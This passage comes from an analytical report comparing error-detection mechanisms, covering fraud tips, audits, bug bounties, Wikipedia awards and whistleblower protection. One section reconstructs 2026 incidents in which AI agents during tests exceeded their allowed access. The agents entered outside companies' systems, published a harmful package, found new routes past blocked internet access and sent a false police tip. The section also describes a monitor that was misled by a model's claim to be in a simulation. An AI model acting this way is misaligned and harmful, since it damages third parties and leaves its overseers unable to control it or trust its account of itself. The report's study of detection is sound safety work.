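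A broad safe harbour could leave injured people without the evidence they need, and let a careless company escape liability by reporting promptly. A narrower version could follow American aviation law, under which people who sue over a crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence but can still establish the facts in other ways. Wei and Heim would instead run separate systems for learning and for punishment, because the fear of fines discourages the voluntary reports that learning depends on.

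McGregor's own advice to companies is more cautious. He recommends that they collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but if it didn't share the lessons, the other nine companies in the example would still take an average of 60 days to find the flaw.

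## Who notices first: cases where several mechanisms faced the same error

Mechanisms are easier to compare when several of them faced the same error. Supporters of each mechanism can point to errors that it caught first, but the other mechanisms often had no chance to catch those errors. For example, a bounty hunter can't see what a company's internal agents are doing, and a monitor that reads transcripts won't detect that a customer has complained. Most cases in which several mechanisms faced the same error come from outside AI, but a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026 has added some.

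### Fraud inside organisations

A colleague, an auditor or a program that scans payments may be the first to catch an employee who steals. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks investigators how their cases were discovered. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that those investigators worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration before detection |
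|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 4% | 7 months |
| External audit | 3% | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 2% | 24 months |

Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Tips look best by share of cases detected, and automated monitoring looks better than tips or audits by duration, but both comparisons can mislead.

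Suppose several mechanisms can detect the same frauds, each with a constant chance of success every month, and each fraud is credited to the mechanism that detects it first. A weak mechanism will be first less often than a strong one. But the frauds credited to it will have lasted no longer on average, because it can only be first if it detects them before the others do. The mechanisms would therefore detect different shares of the frauds, but the median duration of those frauds would be the same, which is what ACFE found for tips, internal audits and management reviews.

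If this model is right, tips supply 43% of the combined rate of detection. The median fraud would last about 28 months (12 divided by 0.43) if only tips could detect it, and 80 months if only internal audits could. Tips and internal audits therefore detect fraud at very different rates, even though they share the 12-month figure.

Automated monitoring and external audits don't fit the pattern, so they probably catch different frauds from the other mechanisms or operate in different organisations. An external auditor who comes once a year may mostly find what everyone else has missed, which would explain the 18 months. The low share for automated monitoring is also hard to interpret, because it can't catch anything in organisations that don't use it.

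A formal channel for tips may also help end frauds sooner. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations that had one and 17 months in those that didn't, though organisations with a channel may also be better run in other ways.

The sample excludes frauds that nobody caught. The figures also only partly apply to AI, because employees make good informants on fraud when they work beside the person committing it, and an AI agent often has nobody working beside it.

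### Village roads in Indonesia

In the experiment described in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned oversight mechanisms among more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. This avoided the problem of comparing different frauds in different places. In some villages he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and officials knew this before building began. In others he invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these he also handed out anonymous comment forms.

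To measure theft, engineers took samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 19%. The meetings reduced it by about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The invitations brought more people to the meetings and reduced the theft of wages, but not the theft of materials. A worker knows whether he has been paid and has his own reason to complain if he hasn't, but hardly anyone can tell by looking at a road how much stone is underneath.

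Auditors did better than ordinary people in Olken's villages but much worse in ACFE's fraud cases. These results are compatible if the people nearby do well only when they can see the error. An accounts clerk can recognise a false invoice, but a villager can't see a missing layer of gravel. Unlike ACFE, Olken measured how much theft each mechanism prevented, so the experiment doesn't show how many days either would have taken to find a theft that had already happened.

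### AI agents in 2026

In 2026, several developers' AI agents acted on outside websites and systems that they should have left alone, mostly during tests. The developers' staff, monitors and testing partners, the affected organisations, and outside researchers all had some chance of noticing.

OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of its most serious incident, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates for three others. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) covers the visa applications, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) covers the incidents with Google's Gemini.

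| Incident | Began | First noticed | Affected party told | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse an internal service | 12 May | About 26 May, by OpenAI staff | Internal | 5–6 July, but returned on 8 July |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, that OpenAI's agents were involved | Intrusion over by 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
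| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Spring | OpenAI's date not public; outside researchers published on 4 September | Not public | Not public |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April for the earliest | 24 July, by Anthropic | From 27 July | Tests stopped on 23 July |
| Harmful package on a public software registry (part of the case above) | Date not public | Within about an hour, by the registry's automatic checks | After Anthropic's review | Removed after about an hour |
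| An earlier Claude model enters outside systems | January | August, by Anthropic staff | Date not public | Date not public |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | By late July, when the testing partner notified developers | Date not public | Weeks before 18 September |
| Claude model submits visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September, by Anthropic | 8 October | None processed |
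| Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September, by Anthropic | 7 October | Marked as spam, date not public |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI first had a chance to stop its agents around 26 May, two weeks after they began misusing a service in its research environment. An internal team saw some of the activity, including internet access that should have been blocked, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate its significance. OpenAI hasn't said whether that team could have stopped the agents, so if the detection delay runs until someone able to act knows of the error, it's unclear whether it ended in May.

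On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert a day after the agents began taking control of the service. Staff traced the activity to a particular test, but the on-call responders advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The activity continued for another week, until the service failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff opened a security incident and had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours later.

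That repair lasted 47 hours. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents again reached the internet through the service. Staff had blocked the routes they knew about, but the agents found another. Some of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier fault was still unfixed, and rebuilding the service couldn't undo what the model had learned.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents were inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July, within five days of its start. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, it didn't yet suspect its own agents and was only checking, as a customer, whether its data was safe.

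On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about other activity inside the company, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they called, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Each company had been missing half of the explanation. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't switch off the agents, while OpenAI, which could, didn't know where they had been. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that it was responsible. OpenAI then took until 29 July to find and shut down a last running copy from the family of models mainly involved.

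OpenAI says a monitor it has since deployed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but showing that a monitor would catch an incident is easier after studying that incident. The alert on 27 June also shows that a timely warning may not be enough. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had applied in June, staff would have had to justify letting the test run. But it will also interrupt legitimate work whenever a false alarm is hard to dismiss.

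### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. When suspicious transcripts turned up that day, it stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks but took about a day to find after the search began.

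The three incidents involved six runs, or one run in 23,501. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. If the checks covered one run in 20, an incident confined to a single run would have a 5% chance of being in the sample, and one spread over four runs a 19% chance.

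Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything.

One part of the error had ended much sooner. A Claude model had published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it, including one belonging to a security company. The removal prevented further installations but did not alert Anthropic, which discovered the incident only in its July search.

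The search also missed an incident. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar). There was another, from January, which staff came across in August.

Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the three incidents it had found in July. It reports that monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the case with the harmful package, because they treated as true the model's statement that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account can therefore repeat the agent's mistake, and adding more monitors of the same kind would then help little.

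### One testing partner and several developers

On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests involved in all of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Irregular told Axios that it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and that the Gemini incidents came from the same security problems. Those incidents had happened in May. Sabin mentions similar breaches with models from OpenAI and Meta.

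The dates suggest that one warning led to another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers, all in less than two weeks. Google may already have known. Its model stopped when it recognised that the companies were real, which left a clear sign of the problem in the transcripts. But the published accounts don't give the date when anyone at Google first read the transcripts.

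Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet for months. The public silence lasted about seven weeks from Irregular's notice. Google says it contacted the affected companies, but without a date, outsiders can't calculate how long those companies were unaware.

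Outsiders also made the German wiki incident public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the site. They published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. In both cases, the outsiders may not have been the first to notice the incident.

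The wiki kept an edit history, which let the researchers reconstruct deleted pages, much as Wikipedia's history lets researchers measure how long corrections take. But the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, and a public edit history gives little protection when nobody is reading it.

### Forms sent to public bodies

Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. They then found that it had been marked as spam on their website and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label had stopped the tip before anyone recognised the error. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent time investigating it before Anthropic called.

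When Anthropic reported the visa applications, the one from May had been in the State Department's system for four to five months and the 19 from August for five to ten weeks.

Anthropic's July search couldn't have caught most of these errors. It covered only cybersecurity tests, and the false tip came from a model practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages. In addition, 19 of the 20 visa applications hadn't yet been submitted when the search took place. Companies that search their records because of a rival's disclosure will tend to look for the kind of error the rival disclosed.

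After Anthropic reported the incidents, White House officials said AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the officials didn't specify any penalties. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that finding incidents to report can be expensive.

### Comparing who noticed

These cases give little support to the argument for relying on affected parties. The accounts show whether the affected organisation noticed in only four cases. Hugging Face did, while the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached did not. A sample of four is far too small to give a reliable rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%.

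The four also differ in ways that matter more than the percentage. Hugging Face is a technology company that suffered a large intrusion over three days, while the police received one form among many. If a form or login looks ordinary, the recipient has nothing unusual to notice, even when the error is serious for the developer.

Affected people did better at noticing the error when GPT-5.6 deleted files, where the damage was obvious. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand, but it was the people with missing files who could say what had happened. This matches the Indonesian experiment, in which villagers protected the wages they could count.

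The way these cases became known also understates how often affected parties notice first. An organisation might detect and stop an intrusion without ever discovering that an AI agent was responsible, and its case would then be recorded as an ordinary break-in. This could have happened with Hugging Face if OpenAI hadn't found the credentials.

Automated checks had the shortest delays, about an hour for PyPI and a day for the alert on 27 June. Their main weakness was coverage, because even a fast program can't flag an incident in a transcript it never receives. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and its longest delays occurred there. The June alert was an exception, because the program worked but people then let the test continue for eight days.

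OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover, within three days, incidents it had overlooked for months. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 27 June and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, Anthropic would have found the incidents by 30 June, 24 days sooner. But a company that doesn't consider an alert serious enough to stop a test is unlikely to warn its competitors about it.

Disclosure can't replace detection, since somebody has to find the first case. It also works best when the same cause affects several companies, as it did with Irregular's clients. If a fault were specific to one company's software, its rivals would find nothing when they checked their own.

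### Incidents missing from the record

All these comparisons leave out undiscovered incidents, which could change the ranking. Mowshowitz makes this point on the blog thezvi about OpenAI models that left their test environments. In most known cases, the models left to announce that they had completed a task, and the announcements revealed that they had left. If other models left for reasons that didn't involve telling anyone, people may never have found out.

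The number of incidents per company is just as unreliable. Anthropic accounts for five of the nine rows in the table, but a developer that never searched its records might have none.

Recent detection delays will also look shorter than they really are. An incident that began in August and was discovered by early December has a delay of at most about four months. Anthropic's January incident took six to eight months to surface. If an incident with a seven-month delay began in August, nobody will know about it until around March 2027. Average delays calculated now therefore leave out some slow discoveries, especially among the latest incidents.

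Comparing two independent lists of errors can sometimes give an estimate of how many remain undetected, but it doesn't work here. Anthropic found three incidents in July, and the affected organisations it reached had reported none. No incident appears on both lists, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Anthropic's later, wider search did find the same incidents again, but the company already knew about them and used similar methods, so the two searches weren't independent.

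### An experiment with planted errors

To find out which mechanism notices first, researchers would have to plant harmless errors in a working AI system and let all the mechanisms look for them at the same time. They would need a willing developer, along with some of its users and outside organisations that had agreed to receive test errors. Only a few people would know when and where the errors had been planted.

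The planted errors should vary in who can see them. An agent could move a user's file to a hidden backup, which the user might notice. It could send a partner organisation a plausible but false form, which only the recipient or someone reading the agent's logs would see. Or it might give one group of users slightly worse answers, which would show up only when someone compared many conversations. Researchers would start the errors at random times and mix them with unusual but correct actions, so that they could also count false corrections.

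The test should continue after the first report. ACFE's figures record only the mechanism that found each fraud first, so nobody knows when the others would have found it. In this test, people using each mechanism would report privately to the researchers, who would leave a planted error in place for, say, 90 days and record when each mechanism found it. The researchers would pass on any real errors immediately. User reports would be the hardest to keep separate from the other mechanisms, because users complain in public and the developer's staff read what they write.

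Suppose one mechanism finds half of the errors of a given kind, another finds 70%, and they miss errors independently. The experiment would need about 95 planted errors of that kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three kinds, it would need about 285. Fewer would be enough if both mechanisms tended to find the same errors.

A second part could test disclosure by rivals. Researchers would plant the same flaw at several companies and, once one had found it, warn a randomly chosen half of the rest. The difference in detection delay between the warned and unwarned companies would show how much time the warning saved. Researchers could repeat this with a related flaw to find out whether a warning also helps companies find flaws that are similar but not identical.

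Planted errors might still be easier or harder to find than real ones. Staff who know about the experiment may also search harder for a while, which is a reason to run it for a year rather than a month. OpenAI already plans to test its security controls regularly with automated probes and decoys. Placing some of those probes where users, auditors and consenting outside organisations can see them would allow a direct comparison, which the 2026 incidents can't provide.

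## What makes correctors show up: money, recognition, self-interest and protection

A person who notices an error may not report it. Reporting takes time and can get an employee fired, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can ask again, and may assume that thousands of other users have already complained. Supporters of bounties think money is the best way to overcome this reluctance. Others have more confidence in recognition, self-interest, or laws that protect employees who speak up.

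### Waiting for someone else to report

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the basic problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know about an error. If at least one of them reports it, they all gain b, but everyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

A person who reports gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b only if somebody else reports. If each of the others stays silent with probability q, all n − 1 of them do so with probability q^(n−1), so reporting is worth the cost only when b × q^(n−1) is greater than c. The two choices are equally good when each person stays silent with probability

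q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody reports is then q^n. The table shows the results if a correction is worth $100 to each person and a report takes $20 worth of time, so c/b is 0.2.

| People who know of the error | Chance that a given person reports it | Chance that nobody does | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.6 |
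| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 1.6 |

Beyond about ten people, the size of the crowd hardly affects the chance that nobody acts, which levels off at c/b, here 20%. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) finds the same limit for passers-by who could rescue an injured person. In a large crowd, making reports easier therefore helps more than adding people. If a better form halved the cost to $10, the chance that nobody in a crowd of 100 reports would fall to about 10%.

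Experiments only partly support this theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. Contrary to the theory, though, larger groups did not end up without a volunteer more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) describes this as the typical result. Raising the cost of volunteering doesn't always have the predicted effect either. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played once, in groups of three to about 100, and a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups.

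One likely explanation is that some people report errors whatever others do. If only 5% of people are like this, a random group of 100 has a 0.6% chance of containing none of them. Wikipedia's patrollers seem to be such people. A mechanism that relies on them has to keep them, which is different from persuading everyone else to report a few errors.

The dilemma also assumes that people already know about the error, but many errors take effort to find. Ginzburg models people who search for a fact and share it with their contacts. Each extra contact might find the fact, but also gives people a reason to search less. More contacts leave everyone better informed when people tend to find a fact early or not at all, but less informed when most finds take a long search. The model is about voters and Ginzburg didn't test it on data, but it fits the Wikipedia evidence, in which editors removed obvious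 vandalism within minutes and left obscure falsehoods up for months.

Some corrections need several volunteers. A Community Note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, so a person who rates a note that few others will rate has probably wasted the effort. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) models this situation, in which volunteers spend effort even if too few people join them. If nobody else is volunteering, nobody has a reason to start. A reward divided among the volunteers can provide one, because someone who volunteered alone would collect all of it.

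### Paying the first finder

Suppose the operator adds a prize r for the first report, and chance decides the winner if several people report at once. Each person now compares the cost of reporting with

b × q^(n−1) + r × (1 − q^n) / (n(1 − q)).

The second term is the prize multiplied by the reporter's chance of winning it. In the example with 100 people, a $20 prize lowers the chance that nobody reports from 20% to about 11%. A $50 prize lowers it to about 4%, the same as for two people with no prize. But the $50 prize also raises the average number of reports from 1.6 to 3.1, so somebody has to read more duplicates.

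Real bounty hunters respond less to money than this calculation suggests, at least on average. Using HackerOne data, Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to reward size is between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the rewards would bring in only 7% to 15% more valid reports. At the upper figure, a company that wanted 50% more would have to pay nearly eight times as much for each. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers have strong motives besides money, such as experience and reputation.

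An average over all reports can hide a larger effect on the serious ones. In July 2024, Google raised its bug bounties, by up to 200% for flaws in the highest-impact tier. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google then received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced researchers who had shifted to the better-paid flaws, and some from highly skilled newcomers. Other things may have changed at Google that summer, so the higher bounties may not explain the whole rise.

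The two studies are compatible. Doubling the average reward may not make someone who looks for bugs in the evenings search for longer, but it may well change which target they choose. If so, a company would get more from raising its top rewards than from raising all of them. Some of the extra reports may be drawn away from other companies, since existing programmes on HackerOne lost reports whenever a new one opened.

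Money also can't attract people who don't know about it or can't take part. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends advertising bounties inside the chatbot itself and giving people with no record in security research a test environment where they could earn a place in the private programmes. Both measures would help reach users who find a serious fault by accident.

### Awards for Wikipedia's editors

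Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, but they give each other barnstars, small badges that recipients can display on their personal pages. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to a random selection of the most productive 1% of editors. The recipients then did 60% more editing than the control group.

In a second experiment, *No Praise without Effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt gave awards to editors with different levels of activity. The awards led only the very active editors to do more work and made the less active ones more likely to leave.

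Gallus (2017) got a better result with beginners in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*. The experiment covered about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an award. The award raised the share still active the next month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The awards had no cash value and most recipients used pseudonyms, so they can't have expected the award to help their careers much.

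These results conflict for people who edit little. A newcomer may take an award as a welcome, while someone who has edited occasionally for years may think it means they have done enough. The experiments also measured editing in general and did not time the removal of errors, so a 60% rise in activity may have produced a much smaller rise in corrections.

Community Notes contributors are rewarded mainly by seeing their notes appear under posts, which seldom happens for most of them. If each note has a 10% chance of appearing, someone who writes five has a 59% chance of having none published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that contributors write more after one of their notes has appeared, so the falling share of notes that appear is likely to drive volunteers away.

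AI writers could make this worse by displacing human notes. Readers would lose little if the AI notes are as good, but people who stop writing may also stop rating, and X relies on people for all of its ratings. X could reduce this risk by telling raters when a note they approved appears and how many people have read it.

### People who gain from exposing an error

Some people have a direct interest in exposing an error. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main stock market regulator, 7%.

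Investors in the companies' shares and debt had lost the money, but they exposed only about 3% of the frauds. The volunteer's dilemma could explain this. Investors lose a great deal together, but one who owns 0.01% of the shares would pay the full cost of an investigation and get 0.01% of the benefit. According to Dyck and colleagues, reputation was also a weak motive for most people except journalists, who could make their names by exposing a fraud at a big company.

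Attention has a similar effect when AI companies make mistakes in public. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, disputed the claim. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* quotes Bloom calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". It also quotes Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who mocked the post. Weil deleted it.

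Bloom could recognise the error immediately, and the claim misrepresented his own website. LeCun and Hassabis, who worked for OpenAI's competitors, helped spread the correction but didn't find the error. Rivals have little reason to publicise a mistake that their own models also make.

### OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians much more to check by posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

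金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. An OpenAI spokesperson told the public, according to the Chinese news site, that the company welcomes scrutiny and withdraws any paper it can't repair. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, but in 金融界's account it credits nobody with finding the error. The finder could have been an outsider who wanted the credit, a specialist who needed the result or one of OpenAI's own staff, so the case doesn't show which motive worked.

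The withdrawals were very quick by academic standards. In a study of COVID-19 research cited by Science Chronicle (2025), the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal papers. But OpenAI's three withdrawals are only the first. If someone finds a mistake in another of the 722 manuscripts in 2028, the average time to withdrawal will be much longer.

In *On mass-produced math*, a review published four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) called such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They counted complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, for 42% of the results. Such proofs leave a reader much less to check. OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement of its result takes nine lines. A reader needs only to confirm that those nine lines express the intended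 claim and let the computer check the rest. By the time of the review, someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the computer check, but nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

The zeta function is among the most famous subjects in mathematics, so it attracts volunteers. A manuscript on an obscure problem may have only a handful of qualified readers, and some may refuse. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians, formed to protect mathematics from AI, urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and said that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted the statement. OpenAI can pay staff to check manuscripts, but specialists who feel a company is using them as free labour may stop volunteering.

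Anger can also produce corrections. In August, mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in an earlier set of results. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the company took responsibility for the results being correct and promised small updates to the paper that week.

Attention attracts people who create errors as well as people who correct them. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, compared 83 hoax articles with genuine articles created on the same days. They measured traffic to the related articles that each one linked to, in the week before and the week after its creation. Traffic tended to be more concentrated in the week before creation for hoaxes than for genuine articles, which suggests that hoaxers follow public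 attention. The sample consists of hoaxes that had survived for over a month or made the news, so it may not represent the ones that editors delete within an hour.

### Rewards and protection for insiders

Employees often know about an error long before outsiders do, but they have the most to lose by reporting it. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who exposed a fraud, that person claimed to have been fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities. In the volunteer's dilemma, this means c is very large for employees. If c is larger than b, an employee won't report the error even if nobody else knows about it.

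American law offers large payments to offset this cost. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries where these lawsuits were unavailable. This suggests that the payments matter, but health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the gap probably overstates their effect.

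Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, according to its annual report. More than 14,000 came from two people, and staff had to sort through all the tips. The SEC paid awards to 47 people that year, though many of the other tips were still under investigation or too recent to have led to a penalty.

These payments fit AI errors poorly because they depend on a penalty or a recovery. An employee who reports that a safeguard has stopped working may not have found fraud or a breach of securities law, in which case there would be no money to share. Even a new reward tied to AI fines might be too small. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000. Many senior AI researchers earn more than that in a year and own shares that could lose value if their report became public.

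Protection from retaliation therefore matters more in AI than the size of the reward. California has had the clearest rules for AI developers since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

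California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on the state's general protections for people who report illegal conduct. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most errors users complain about, such as wrong medical answers. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, but neither it nor SB 53 pays whistleblowers.

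Legal protection does little if employees have promised to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Several of its current and former employees then asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns with the public. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), said that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

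Private funds could reward people for reporting dangerous conduct that breaks no law and leads to no fine. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* mentions a proposal for organisations to offer large rewards to people who disclose serious dangers that AI companies are hiding. Such a fund would need lawyers, because it could end up paying people to break confidentiality agreements or reveal information useful to attackers.

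### When pay displaces unpaid effort

Critics of bounties worry that people who report errors out of decency may stop if payment makes it feel like badly paid work. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether payment weakens other motives among Israeli school pupils collecting door to door for charity. Pupils who received 1% of what they collected brought in about a third less than unpaid pupils. Those who received 10% did better, but still collected slightly less than the unpaid pupils.

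In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered some Swedish students about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the payment lowered the share who agreed from 52% to 30%. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. The payment had no significant effect on men.

*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found, by contrast, that gifts such as T-shirts and gift cards brought in more donors. More valuable gifts brought in even more. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have given blood at a nearby drive without gifts.

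Displacement seems most likely when the payment is small and people see the task as a favour. Security researchers already treat bug hunting as skilled work, so a bounty is unlikely to offend them unless it is very low. OpenAI's recent average of $250 for a safety report might be low enough to do so. A chatbot user who clicks a button to report a false answer is more like a blood donor, and a payment of 50 cents might do more harm than a message saying that the report led to a fix.

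The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that many people already look for weaknesses in AI models for fun and post the results on Twitter. A reward could persuade them to tell the developer first, but if it came with a long application and a non-disclosure agreement, some would rather post the result and enjoy the attention. Letting people donate the reward or take public credit once the fault is fixed would preserve some of their motives other than money.

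### Choosing a motive for each kind of error

Money works best for faults that take skill and time to find, especially if the largest rewards go to the most serious ones. It is a poor choice for small errors that anyone can see, because checking and paying for thousands of duplicate reports could cost more than the errors do. An easy reporting form and an acknowledgement are probably enough for those.

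Recognition suits steady work better than money does when no single payment would cover that work, as with patrolling edits or rating notes. It is especially useful for keeping the few people who do most of the work. Self-interest produces quick corrections when an error harms someone who can recognise it or involves a famous name, but it can't be relied on when many people each lose a little. When only employees can see an error, they need protection first, because even a generous reward may not make up for a lost career.

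These recommendations rest mostly on evidence from software, Wikipedia and corporate fraud. An AI developer could test them by planting harmless errors in its product and randomly assigning users to four groups. The first group would see an ordinary report button. The second would also learn what happened to their reports and could have their names published. The third would get a payment for the first valid report, and the fourth would get both the recognition and the payment. Researchers would compare how many planted errors each group reported, how soon, and with how many false reports.

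The payments should stop halfway through. If previously paid users then reported fewer errors than users who were never offered payment, the payments had displaced unpaid effort. The planted errors should include some that anyone could see and some that take an hour to confirm, since the best reward may differ between the two kinds.

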